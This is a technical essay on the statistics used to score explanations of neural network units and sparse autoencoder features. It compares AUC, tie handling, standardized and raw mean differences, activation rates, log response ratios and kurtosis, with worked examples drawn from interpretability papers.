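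Standardized mean differences are unaffected only by changes of unit and shifts of the zero point. In the running example, taking the square root of every activation lowers B's control-standardized difference from 2.56 to 1.05 and raises A's from 1.28 to 1.34. A now scores higher than B, although the order of the activations hasn't changed. Their AUCs remain 0.61 and 0.89. Whether AUC's insensitivity to such transformations is a strength depends on whether the distances between activations are meaningful. The main argument for scores based on magnitude is that they are.

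The function has to be strictly increasing, and ReLU, one of the most common operations in neural networks, is not. It replaces every negative value with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a neuron's value is −1 on a picture of a dog and −3 on a control photograph. The dog picture ranks higher before ReLU, but the two tie at zero afterward. The same neuron can therefore have two different AUCs for the same explanation, depending on whether the evaluator records its value before or after ReLU.

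### Ties and silent units

Ties matter because many units output exactly zero on a large share of inputs, and those inputs all tie with each other.

The AUC formula that Kopf and colleagues print in the CoSy paper has no term for ties. It counts a pair only when the concept activation is strictly higher, so a tie earns nothing. This makes little difference to A and a great deal to B:

| Explanation | Wins | Ties | Losses | AUC with half credit | Strict wins only |
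|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 1 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| B | 24 | 13 | 13 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Inputs matching B win 24 pairs and lose 13, but counting only strict wins gives them a score of 0.48, which suggests that they activate the unit slightly less than the controls do. The same count gives the controls 0.26, so each set would appear to be lower than the other. With half credit for ties, the two scores always add up to 1 (here 0.61 and 0.39), and 0.5 means that wins and losses balance.

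The strict score equals the AUC minus half the share of tied pairs. If the unit's activation is zero on a share z₁ of the concept set and z₀ of the control set, those zeros alone make a share z₁ × z₀ of pairs tie. An SAE feature that is inactive on 99 percent of ordinary text will also be inactive on about 99 percent of the text matching an irrelevant explanation, so about 98 percent of pairs tie. The AUC is correctly 0.5, but the strict score is about 0.01. If the text matching another explanation activates the feature 40 percent of the time, forty times as often as ordinary text, and the nonzero activations are about equally strong in both sets, the AUC is about 0.7 and the strict score is 0.40. Someone who treats 0.5 as the strict score's chance level would wrongly reject this second explanation.

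The strict rule gives no credit for a zero on a matching input, on the grounds that the explanation predicted the unit would activate. But the rule's chance level depends on how often the unit is silent, so scores for different units are not comparable. The rule can also reverse the ranking of two explanations of the same unit. Against the ten controls of the running example, an explanation whose five matching inputs each give an activation of 0.5 scores 0.50 under either rule. One whose inputs give 0, 0, 0, 20 and 20 scores 0.55 with half credit and 0.40 without.

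Psychologists meet the same problem when many people choose the lowest answer on a scale. Ruscio and Gera reanalysed a survey in which 516 people rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to accept an offer of sex from a stranger. Among women, 82 percent chose the lowest answer, compared with 26 percent of men. Ruscio and Gera report a probability of superiority of 0.82 for men over women, with half credit for ties. At least 21 percent of man-woman pairs tie at the lowest answer, so giving ties no credit would reduce the score to about 0.71 or less.

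The missing term probably did little harm to CoSy's published results. A classifier's output neurons rarely give exactly the same value twice, and a channel's grid averages to zero only if the channel is inactive everywhere in the picture. Software that computes the area under the ROC curve with the usual trapezoid rule also gives ties half credit, even though the paper's formula doesn't. The omission is a risk for anyone who programs the printed formula and applies it to SAE features.

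### The ceiling

If activations in both sets follow normal distributions, AUC can be calculated from the means and standard deviations. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the true mean and standard deviation for matching inputs, and μ₀ and σ₀ those for controls. Draw one activation from each. Their difference is also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance σ₁² + σ₀², and the AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

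AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. When the two standard deviations are equal, the divisor is √2 times their common value, so

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

| d | AUC | Share of pairs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 7.9% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.23% |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 0.001% |

Raising d from 1 to 2 adds 0.16 to the AUC, while raising it from 3 to 6 adds less than 0.02. Good and excellent explanations therefore get almost the same AUC, particularly in papers that round to two decimals. In CoSy's check on neurons of known class, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 on all four networks, although the highest average control-standardized difference was about twice the lowest.

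When an average AUC is close to 1, it mostly reflects how many explanations failed. On ResNet18, the correct labels had a mean AUC of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.09. AUC cannot exceed 1, so the scores cannot be spread evenly around that mean. For example, 48 neurons at almost exactly 1 and two at about 0.55 would produce these figures.

Odds separate high scores better than percentages do. *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* (Wuensch, 2015) lists both. A d of 2.67 corresponds to 97 percent, or odds of about 32 to 1, and a d of 3.33 corresponds to 99 percent, or odds of 99 to 1. But odds only rescale the percentages. Once every matching input exceeds every control, as with C, the odds are infinite, and raising C's activations further does not change them.

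How much this matters depends on the purpose. A unit with an AUC of 1 is already a perfect detector on the test inputs, so an engineer who only needs a detector has no problem. But someone who wants to know which of two texts better describes the unit's strongest activations can't tell from the AUC if both texts score 0.99. Meissel and Yao (2024), in *Using Cliff's Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure*, write that such statistics have no drawbacks apart from having been harder to calculate. That may be fair for educational research, where a d of 3 is very rare, but not for units that respond to their own class with a d of 6 or more.

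Scores in the lower part of the scale also need careful interpretation. In CoSy's check, random labels had mean AUCs between 0.44 and 0.49, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.23. If the scores are roughly normal, about one random label in seven on ResNet18 has an AUC above 0.70, close to the 0.71 that corresponds to Cohen's "large" d of 0.8. Pictures of one class resemble each other, so a neuron probably responds to all of them at a similar level, which can by chance be well above the middle of the control set.

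Matching inputs in the control set lower the maximum AUC, though less than they lower the maximum control-standardized difference. If a share p of the controls match the concept and activate the unit as strongly as the concept set does, pairs that include those controls score half a point on average, so the AUC cannot exceed 1 − p/2. For "dogs" on ImageNet, the AUC can still reach nearly 0.95, while the control-standardized difference stays below 3.

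### Unequal variances and unequal sets

The general formula also gives the effect of a wide concept set. With a mean difference of 2 and a control standard deviation of 1, the scores under normal distributions are:

| Concept standard deviation | Control-standardized difference | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.65 |

The drop is justified because at a standard deviation of 5, about a third of the matching inputs activate the unit less than the average control does, and a good explanation should have fewer such inputs.

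The expression inside Φ is d* divided by √2, so for normal activations AUC ranks explanations exactly as d* does. The two rankings differ when the extra spread lies above the controls. C has a d* of only 1.47, which the formula would convert to an AUC of 0.85, but counting its pairs gives an AUC of 1. Activations that cannot go below zero have much more room to vary upward than downward, so evaluators should count pairs instead of converting from d.

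Published conversions also contain errors. *Effect size measures in a two-independent-samples case with nonnormal and nonhomogeneous data* (Li, 2015) omits the √2 from its formula, which would convert a d of 0.8 to 0.79 instead of 0.71, although the benchmarks printed just below the formula (0.56, 0.64 and 0.71) are correct. Meissel and Yao equate a d of 0.8 with a Cliff's delta of 0.47, but the correct delta is 0.43. They used Cohen's measure of how much two normal curves fail to overlap, which is a different quantity.

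They also describe a delta of 0 as complete overlap between the two distributions, but it only means that wins and losses balance. Suppose half the pictures matching "dogs" activate a unit more than any control does, and the other half activate it less than any control. The two sets do not overlap, yet delta is 0 and the AUC is 0.5, the same as for an explanation that has nothing to do with the unit.

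Li tested six effect sizes in 810 simulated conditions that included skewed and heavy-tailed data, groups of unequal size, and standard deviations that differed by a factor of two. The two that were generally robust were the probability of superiority with half credit for ties and, slightly behind it, a version of d that discards the highest and lowest 20 percent of each group before taking the means. The simulations had at most 300 observations, and neither group was more than three times the size of the other. Like those of Delacre and colleagues, they therefore do not cover CoSy's design.

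AUC estimates a quantity that does not depend on set sizes. In the height example, Ruscio and Gera calculate that Cohen's d can range from 1.93 to 2.08 depending on the share of men in the sample, while the probability of superiority stays at 0.92. Because AUC does not account for set sizes, a high value can be misleading for a rare concept. It does not show how many of the unit's strong activations come from non-matching inputs.

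The score still depends on the make-up of each set, but weights can correct for this. Ruscio and Gera weight each pair by the product of its two members' weights, then take the weighted average of the pairs' points. They used this on a telephone survey with too many Democrats and Republicans and too few Independents. An evaluator could use it to give ImageNet's many dog photographs less weight in the control set, or to restore the natural proportion of silent inputs after sampling equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts.

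Unequal variances also affect the choice of significance test. The Mann-Whitney test is usually used with AUC, but its standard form calculates the expected variation by assuming that both sets come from the same distribution. A broad explanation can violate that assumption even when the AUC is 0.5. The Brunner-Munzel test, published in 2000, tests the relevant hypothesis, that the AUC is 0.5, without requiring the two distributions to have the same shape. As described earlier, it finds the position of each concept activation among the controls and of each control activation among the concept set. It then estimates the standard error of the AUC from how much these positions vary within each set. *Analysis of Large Scale Web Experiments Using Sequences of Estimators* (Fellows, 2018) adapts the test to website experiments, where a few exceptional users can dominate an average.

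### Searching for the label with the highest AUC

AUC can also be used to produce explanations. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which searches a labelled dataset for the label with the highest AUC for a given neuron. On ImageNet it chooses among the 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories such as "truck", and it can join labels with AND, OR and NOT. There are far too many combinations to try, so INVERT adds one label at a time and keeps only the best few combinations at each step. The control set is every image that does not match the label. The printed formula counts only strict wins, as CoSy's does.

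Earlier methods scored labels by overlap. Network Dissection compares the image region where a neuron is active with a mask that outlines the object. Its score, intersection over union (IoU), is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. Network Dissection requires a mask for every object, whereas INVERT needs only a label for the whole image.

Bykov and colleagues compared the two methods on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. The percentages of neurons for which each method found the right label were:

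| Network (training data) | INVERT (AUC) | Network Dissection (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 (ImageNet) | 86.9 | 19.1 |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 82.2 | 19.7 |
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 73.2 | 19.2 |
| Mask R-CNN (MS COCO) | 98.77 | 95.06 |
| FCN (MS COCO) | 95.24 | 95.24 |

The large gaps on ImageNet are weak evidence that AUC is a better statistic than IoU. An output neuron of an ImageNet classifier gives one number for the whole picture, so it has no active region to compare with a mask, and the masks came from rectangles drawn around the objects. The two MS COCO networks label individual pixels, which suits Network Dissection, and the methods perform almost equally well on them. The percentages for Mask R-CNN are consistent with a difference of three labels out of 81. The comparison does show that AUC works where IoU is hard to apply.

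The ceiling on AUC may partly explain why INVERT chose a wrong label for more than a quarter of these ResNet18 neurons. The correct label typically has an AUC of about 0.98 or 0.99, and a similar class can score almost as high. With about 20 images per class in this test, a few images could determine which label ranks first.

A search for the highest AUC also favours narrow labels. Bykov and colleagues found that the best-scoring explanation was typically a single class, and that requiring broader ones lowered the score. For one ResNet18 neuron, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" covered 0.3 percent of the images and scored 0.96. When they required at least 1 percent coverage, INVERT returned a label built from "public transport" and "motor vehicle" but excluding cars. That label scored 0.82.

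AUC is the average share of controls that a matching input ranks above. If the controls stay the same, the score of "X OR Y" for two separate classes is therefore the average of their two scores, weighted by size, and cannot exceed the higher one. In INVERT, Y's pictures leave the control set, but removing 50 of nearly 50,000 images can raise the score by only about 0.001. A neuron that responds to all trucks will therefore tend to be labeled with whichever kind of truck activates it most. Bykov and colleagues address this by setting a minimum coverage, but the user has to choose it, and the choice changes the explanation.

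INVERT also reports a p-value from the Mann-Whitney test, to guard against labels that fit by chance. A threshold of 0.05 is too lenient, because even if none of the 1,473 single labels were related to a neuron, about 74 would pass on average, and INVERT reports the best of them.

The best label can also be wrong if the right one is missing from the dataset. One ResNet18 neuron was labeled "African chameleon". After Bykov and colleagues added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin watermarks to the dataset, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

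When Kopf and colleagues later used CoSy to compare explanation methods, INVERT had the highest or joint-highest average AUC on five of six networks. They caution that the measure may favour INVERT, which also uses AUC to choose its labels. CoSy's use of fresh images reduces this advantage but does not remove it, because a method that optimizes AUC will still tend to pick narrow labels that score well on AUC.

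## Scores based on activation magnitude

Multiplying the activations on inputs that match explanation C by ten would leave its AUC at 1 but raise its raw mean difference from 19 to 199. Scores based on magnitude reflect this change in size. Whether that is useful depends on what the size of an activation means and what the explanation claims.

### Differences in raw activation

When the control set is fixed, the raw mean difference ranks a unit's explanations in the same order as the control-standardized difference, so it also ranks B above A.

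He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use a difference of this kind for SAE features in language models. SAEExplainer is itself a language model, which they trained to write explanations of features. To score an explanation, another language model writes two groups of texts from it, one that should activate the feature strongly and one that should not. He and colleagues take the highest activation at any token in each text and average these peaks within each group. The score is

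ΔA = A_high − A_low

where A_high and A_low are the two averages. They compared SAEExplainer with the default explanations on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. The average scores over 300 features per layer were:

| Network and layer | Neuronpedia | SAEExplainer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 4.54 | 7.18 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 5.75 | 8.99 | 1.56 |
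| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 18.39 | 28.25 | 1.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 48.71 | 74.30 | 1.53 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 132.03 | 163.56 | 1.24 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 143.40 | 216.31 | 1.51 |

SAEExplainer gains less than 3 points in the first row and 73 in the last, but the relative improvement is about the same. The raw numbers mostly reflect how large activations are in each network. Activation size can also skew the average within a layer, because a feature whose score rises from 500 to 550 adds as much to the average as fifty features that each rise from 1 to 2.

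He and colleagues interpret a large ΔA as evidence that an explanation has sharp boundaries, which seems too generous. In every layer, and for every explanation method they tested, A_low was less than 4 percent of A_high, so ΔA is almost equal to A_high. SAE features are inactive on most text, so unrelated texts will have a low average activation whether or not the explanation is precise. Suppose a feature responds to all program code and the explanation is "code in the Dart language". Texts about Dart would activate it and texts about cooking would not, so ΔA would be high. Only texts that nearly match the explanation, such as Python code, would reveal the mistake.

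### Dividing by the unit's maximum

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) uses near misses of this kind to choose explanations rather than to score them. For each of the 30 images that activate a unit most, its method (CSP) finds the most similar image that activates the unit less than average. It then removes what the two images have in common and looks for the label that best fits the remainder. The top images for one SAE feature nearly all show spiders, and other methods labelled the feature "spider" or "garden spider". Generated images of those labels activated it only weakly, while images of CSP's label, "spider web", activated it strongly.

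To score a label, Bouanani and colleagues generate images from it and compute the Diffusion Mean Activation:

DMA = mean activation on the generated images / highest activation on a set of real images

The result is usually between 0 and 1. Dividing by the maximum makes scores roughly comparable across units with different activation scales, so an evaluator can average them. The divisor is the same for every explanation of a given unit, so DMA ranks those explanations by mean activation alone.

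DMA does not subtract a control mean. If a unit's activation is about 8 on every picture and never exceeds 10, every explanation scores about 0.8. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that a high mean activation does not establish specificity, so they also report AUC. The problem may be worse than usual in their experiments, because in each network they tested the 200 units with the highest mean activation on real images.

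The divisor, the highest recorded activation, also depends on a single input and can be far below what a unit can reach. One Llama feature in He and colleagues' tests had a recorded maximum of 2.97 on Neuronpedia. SAEExplainer described it as film titles containing the word "Hates". A text written from that description, with three invented titles, gave an activation of 12.44, more than four times the recorded maximum. A different collection of real text might have contained such a sentence, which would have cut the scores of all the feature's explanations to about a quarter.

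The third score that Bouanani and colleagues use is a correlation. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, estimates how well each real image fits the label, and they correlate these estimates with the unit's activations. With the category names of a large image collection as candidate labels, the averages over two image classifiers and two SAEs were:

| Labelling method | DMA | AUC | Correlation |
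|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 40.9% | 0.87 | 0.242 |
| CSP, weaker removal | 39.5% | 0.85 | 0.244 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5% | 0.84 | 0.237 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1% | 0.87 | 0.276 |
| SemanticLens | 35.7% | 0.81 | 0.233 |

Linear Explanations comes fourth on DMA, ties for first on AUC and is clearly first on correlation. When Bouanani and colleagues added labels that a vision-language model had written from the contrasting images, CSP moved ahead on AUC, by 0.90 to 0.88, and Linear Explanations kept its lead on correlation. The AUCs have standard errors of 0.06 to 0.08, so the order on AUC is uncertain. The DMA results are more certain, because tests that compared the methods unit by unit gave p-values below 0.0001 for CSP's lead over each of the other three.

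The disagreement comes from how the methods use activations. CSP uses the images that activate a unit most strongly and gives the most weight to the top ones, so it tends to find labels with a high mean activation. Linear Explanations fits a model to the whole range of activations, which is close to what the correlation measures. INVERT's advantage on AUC arose in the same way. A benchmark with only one of these scores would partly test which method resembles that score.

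### A share of the total

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, approaches the problem from the other side. ESSI starts with a concept, such as "horses", and looks for the SAE features in an image generator that represent it, in order to add the concept to pictures or remove it. Baker generates pictures of 20 kinds of object and outlines the object in each with a segmentation model. Each feature's activation is then averaged inside the outlines. With μᵢ for the average of feature i, and a sum that runs over all the features in the SAE, the score is

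μᵢ(concept) / Σⱼ μⱼ(concept) − μᵢ(others) / Σⱼ μⱼ(others)

The first term is the feature's share of all the activation on pictures of the concept, and the second is its share on pictures of the other objects. The score lies between −1 and 1. Baker took it from an earlier method, SAeUron, which averages over the whole picture, including the background.

This score favours features with large activations. Suppose the total is 60 for every kind of object. A feature that responds only to horses, averaging 0.5 on them and 0 on everything else, scores 0.008. Another feature averages 20 on horses and 15 on other objects. It barely distinguishes them but scores 0.083, ten times as much. Baker's next step partly corrects for this by rescaling each feature to a maximum of 1 before a classifier decides how many to keep. But that step considers at most the 64 highest-ranked features, which may not include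 a specific feature with small activations.

An evaluator could instead fix the feature and compare its share of the total activation across concepts, but the other features would then affect the result. If a feature averages 6 on both horses and zebras, but the total across all features is 60 for horses and 120 for zebras, its share is 10 percent for horses and 5 percent for zebras.

### Counting how often a unit fires

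A different response to the problem of scale is to choose a threshold and count the matching inputs that exceed it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do this for vision neurons. They find the activation that only 1 percent of real images exceed, generate images from the explanation, and compute

Activation Rate = share of generated images above that threshold

The images that most strongly activated one neuron in ResNet18 suggested two explanations, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Their Activation Rates were 0.26 and 0.98, so Ji and colleagues kept only the second.

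The Activation Rate depends only on the order of the activations, although it resembles a magnitude score. For example, taking the square root of every activation would not change it. If the real images serve as the control set, the Activation Rate is the height of the ROC curve where 1 percent of controls are above the threshold.

The fixed 1 percent cutoff can give correct explanations of common concepts low scores. More than a tenth of ImageNet's photographs show dogs, so even if a neuron activated more strongly on every dog photograph than on any other picture, fewer than one in ten dog photographs could be in the top 1 percent. If generated images of dogs activate the neuron about as strongly as real ones, the correct explanation has an Activation Rate below 0.1.

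Published averages of this score also need careful reading because they can exclude weak explanations. Ji and colleagues discard every explanation that scores below the initial average and then average the rest, which raises the average of any set of unequal scores. On ResNet50, their method reached 86 percent, against 58 percent for CLIP-Dissect with the same list of candidate concepts. Without this filtering, their method reached 73 percent, so nearly half of its lead came from dropping weak explanations.

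He and colleagues use a higher bar for SAE features. Their "generative accuracy" is the share of ten new sentences whose peak activation exceeds half of the feature's recorded maximum. The choice of threshold can decide which explanation wins. In the running example, the highest control activation is 5:

| Inputs | Above 0 | Above 2.5 (half the maximum) | Above 5 (the maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
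| Explanation A | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Explanation B | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Explanation C | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Control set | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A scores higher than B at the two lower thresholds and lower at the highest. A low threshold tests whether the explanation reliably predicts some activity, and a high one tests whether it ever produces the strongest activity. The bottom row matters because a rate of 5 out of 5 is less impressive when half the controls also pass. Neither He and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues subtract a control rate from their scores, although the 1 percent threshold does fix that rate in advance.

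An explanation can also have a low firing rate because of the feature itself. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this without using explanations. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and recorded the share of new texts on which the feature was active. In a large SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 82 of the 1,347 tested features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

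Flaws in the new texts do not seem to explain why some failed to activate their feature. Human raters, who did not know which texts were which, judged 79 percent of 62 such texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples. They gave the same rating to 83 percent of real examples. One known cause is that a feature for a general concept, such as mathematics, can fail to activate when a feature for a narrower one, such as algebra, is active.

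Sensitivity therefore limits what any explanation can achieve. If a feature fires on only half of the texts that people cannot tell apart from its own examples, about half of A1 will be zero even if the explanation is perfectly worded. An evaluator who knows the sensitivity can avoid blaming the explanation for this. It is uncertain how common such features are, because Tian and colleagues kept only 2,061 of their 10,000 features, leaving out those that were rare or that stopped firing when they shortened the examples. Sensitivity also doesn't measure specificity, because a feature that was active on all text would score 1. And, as Tian and colleagues point out, it treats a barely active feature like a strongly active one.

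### Whether the scale means anything

The argument for using magnitude starts from how a network uses activations. As He and colleagues set out, an SAE approximates a layer's values by the sum

f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

where fᵢ is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that gives the feature's direction, and b is a constant. If fᵢ doubles, the feature adds twice as much to the sum. Neurons work similarly, since the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight. An activation of 20 sends twice as much signal along that path as an activation of 10, and AUC discards this difference. The final effect need not double, because many networks rescale a layer's values before using them, and only an experiment that changes the activation can measure what it does to the output.

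The same formula also implies that raw activations are not comparable across units. Multiplying all of a feature's activations by ten and dividing its direction by ten would leave every product fᵢvᵢ unchanged, and so the network's behavior too. But the raw mean difference for every explanation of that feature would be ten times larger. The totals in ESSI have a related weakness, because adding the activations of different features makes sense only if their directions have about the same length.

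Researchers who study school tests have debated a similar question. In *Metric-Free Measures of Test Score Trends and Gaps with Policy-Relevant Examples*, Ho and Haertel (2006) recommend statistics that no order-preserving change of the score scale can affect. They argue that these are better when nobody can justify treating ten points near the bottom of a scale as the same difference as ten points near the top. AUC is metric-free in this sense. According to Chang (2021), Bond and Lang showed in 2013 that a much-studied gap between the test scores of black and white children in the United States was not robust to arbitrary changes of scale.

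Their argument applies only partly to activations. A test publisher can stretch the upper end of a scale without changing the pupils, but taking the square root of a neuron's activations changes the network, because the next layer multiplies and adds the original values. The scale of a unit is arbitrary only up to a constant factor, and dividing by a suitable number removes that factor, so there is no need to discard the distances between activations as well.

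A better reason to use only the order of activations is that many explanations imply only an order. "Dogs" implies that pictures of dogs activate the unit more than other pictures do, but not how much more. Kopf et al. assume that a good explanation names something that activates the unit strongly, in which case magnitude matters. But explanations chosen for high activation can become too narrow. He et al. trained SAEExplainer to prefer whichever of several candidate explanations produced the highest activation in any text. When they increased the number of candidates from two to six and then ten, more of the resulting texts activated the features strongly, but the explanations became worse at describing how the features affect the model's output. They conclude that pursuing maximum activation narrows the meaning of explanations.

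Psychologists have a separate dispute about whether to divide by a standard deviation at all. Baguley (2009), in *Standardized or simple effect size*, prefers the raw difference, or "simple" effect size, for most purposes. Readers understand the original units better, simpler calculations leave less room for error, and changes in variability do not distort the raw difference. In an experiment on reaction times, the effect was 86 milliseconds for older adults and 53 for younger ones, but the older adults' times varied more, so their standardized effect was smaller (0.58 against 0.83). Baguley cites an argument that standardizing helped create an influential but mistaken finding about age.

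The first reason holds for units of a network. If adding more varied photographs to the control set leaves the mean activation unchanged, the raw difference stays the same but the control-standardized difference changes. The second reason mostly fails, because an activation of 7, unlike a millisecond, means nothing to someone who hasn't studied that unit. The University of Melbourne's *What is an effect size?* quotes the American Psychological Association's advice to prefer unstandardized measures when the units of measurement are meaningful in practice, such as cigarettes smoked per day.

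Baguley also makes an exception for comparing similar effects measured in different units, which applies to averaging over many neurons. Even then, Baguley suggests considering alternatives such as the percentage of the maximum possible score. DMA is close to this, except that most neurons, unlike questionnaires, have no fixed maximum.

### Ratios, and spread that grows with the mean

Dividing one mean by the other also removes the scale. In meta-analysis, the usual form is the log response ratio:

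log response ratio = ln(mean of A1 / mean of A0)

The natural logarithm of the ratio of the two means is 1.10 for A, 1.61 for B and 3.00 for C, whose mean activation is 20 times that of the controls. The logarithm makes increases and decreases symmetrical, so doubling gives 0.69 and halving gives −0.69. Multiplying every activation by ten does not change the score. Because the score compares two means, it still ranks B above A.

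Pustejovsky (2021), in *Implications of mean-variance relationships for standardized mean differences*, explains when a ratio may be the better choice. Suppose several studies count something, such as errors, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. In every study the treatment multiplies the mean by the same factor λ. If the control mean is μ, the control standard deviation is √μ, and the standardized difference is

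(λμ − μ) / √μ = (λ − 1)√μ

When the treatment triples the count (λ = 3), the standardized difference is 2 for a control mean of 1, 4 for a control mean of 4, and 8 for a control mean of 16. A reader comparing these values would think the treatment worked much better in some studies than in others, although it tripled the count in all of them.

Pustejovsky also simulated 60 studies in which students find errors in a text. In every study, the treatment multiplied the proportion of errors found by about 0.7, with slight variation. The estimated I², the share of the variation between results that sampling error does not explain, was 42 percent for the log response ratios and 73 percent for the standardized differences. The control group's mean and the number of errors in the text, both incidental features of how a study was set up, accounted for about 92 percent of the estimated real variation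 in the standardized differences.

Pustejovsky built the simulation around a nearly constant ratio, so it illustrates the mechanism but cannot show that ratios suit real data better. The practical advice is to calculate both statistics, be suspicious of one whose values are skewed or have extreme outliers, and then prefer the one with the lower I² or, if that does not settle the matter, the one that is easier to explain. To help diagnose the problem in network units, an evaluator could plot each unit's control standard deviation against its control mean. If units differ only by a constant factor, the two rise in proportion and the control-standardized difference is safe to use. If the standard deviation grows more slowly than the mean, as with Poisson counts, the same ratio will give higher standardized differences for units with higher control means.

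SAE features can show this pattern because they differ in how often they fire. If a feature is either off or on at a fixed strength, fires on a share q of the controls, and fires λ times as often on matching inputs, its control-standardized difference is (λ − 1)√(q / (1 − q)), which is Pustejovsky's formula for proportions with a single trial. With λ = 30, the score is 2.9 for a feature that fires on 1 percent of controls and 0.29 for one that fires on 0.01 percent. The log response ratio is 3.4 for both. Equal scores may not be appropriate, however, because the first feature fires on 30 percent of matching inputs and the second on only 0.3 percent, so the second explanation is wrong about almost every input it describes.

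Ratios also need both means to be well above zero. If a feature is inactive on every control, the log response ratio is infinite, and if it is inactive on every matching input, the ratio is zero and has no logarithm. The first problem always occurs in tests that choose texts on which the feature is inactive as controls. Units that can take negative values, such as the output neurons of a classifier, may have means of opposite sign, and then the ratio has no sensible interpretation.

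Dividing by a mean just above zero is almost as troublesome. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues report averages of 7.19 and 0.01 on the two groups of texts for SAEExplainer, and 6.50 and 0.02 for explanations written by GPT-5. The ratios are 719 for SAEExplainer and 325 for GPT-5, although the high averages differ by only about a tenth. Rounding could affect the ratios more than that difference does, because a figure printed as 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, which puts SAEExplainer's ratio between about 480 and 1,440.

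A common remedy is to add a small constant to both means, but the ratio then depends on the constant. Adding 0.01 gives ratios of 360 and 217, and adding 1 gives 8.1 and 7.4. The constant also makes the ratio depend on the feature's scale again, since 0.01 is negligible for a feature whose activations reach 200 and large for one whose activations never exceed 0.05.

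## Heavy tails and units that are mostly silent

Much of the trouble with the scores discussed so far comes from two properties of real activations. Many units are exactly zero on most inputs, and a few activations may be far larger than the rest. These properties often occur together but need different remedies.

### What activations look like

The usual measure of heavy tails is kurtosis. For activations a with mean ā and standard deviation s,

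kurtosis = average of ((a − ā) / s)⁴ − 3

Because of the fourth power, the result depends mostly on the most extreme values. Subtracting 3 makes it 0 for a normal curve.

Kurtosis cannot distinguish a heavy-tailed unit from one that is mostly silent. Suppose an SAE feature is 0 on 99 percent of inputs and 1 on the rest. Its kurtosis is 95, almost the same as in the heavy-tailed distributions that Delacre and colleagues simulated, even though its nonzero values don't vary. An evaluator interested in the tails should calculate kurtosis from the nonzero activations alone and report the share of zeros separately.

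*Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons* (Dong and Hu, 2016) measured kurtosis for every neuron in the last seven layers of VGG, an image classifier. It used the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs that later served as controls in CoSy. Kurtosis tended to rise through the convolutional layers, which detect patterns at each position in the picture, and was lowest in the output layer. In every layer except the output, a few neurons had a kurtosis ten to a hundred times the median. Kopf and colleagues checked CoSy's scores on output neurons because those have known labels, but heavy tails are probably mildest in that layer.

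Estimated kurtosis also depends on the number of images. When Dong and Hu drew smaller samples, the estimate was lower, and in the convolutional layers it stabilized only above about 10,000 images. In two of the later layers it was still rising at 50,000. One reason is that a sample of n values cannot have a kurtosis much above n, however selective the neuron is. For CoSy's 50 generated images the limit is about 45, so an evaluator can't learn much from them about the tails of the concept set.

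Neuron activations in other networks can be much closer to a normal distribution. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) studied 454 layers from language, vision, protein and genomic models and reported kurtosis below about 0.3 for most of them. In ESM3, a protein model, kurtosis was near zero in the early and late layers and peaked at about 1.4 in the middle.

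Even when kurtosis is that low, the extremes can be very large. Among 100,000 values from a normal curve, the largest typically lies 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. Simon and colleagues took 5,000 random weighted sums of the neurons in layer 29 of ESM3, where the kurtosis was 1.11, and a sum's largest value typically lay 8.0 standard deviations above its mean. Such an increase in the maximum would nearly halve DMA, the score that divides by a unit's highest recorded activation, even if the explanation fit just as well.

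The "activation outliers" in that paper's title are instead neurons whose activation is large on every input and hardly varies. A constant offset like this does not change the AUC or any standardized mean difference, because it raises both sets equally. It does change DMA and the log response ratio, which do not subtract it.

Constant offsets matter here mainly because they affect how often SAE features fire. An offset can push a new feature so far below zero that it is dead, meaning no input activates it. With identical settings, Simon and colleagues found that almost no features were dead for GPT-2, but 72 percent were for AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. Explanations of a dead feature can't be tested, because every pair of inputs ties and every standard deviation is zero. With heavy tails, a rare extreme input can still activate some features that would otherwise be dead.

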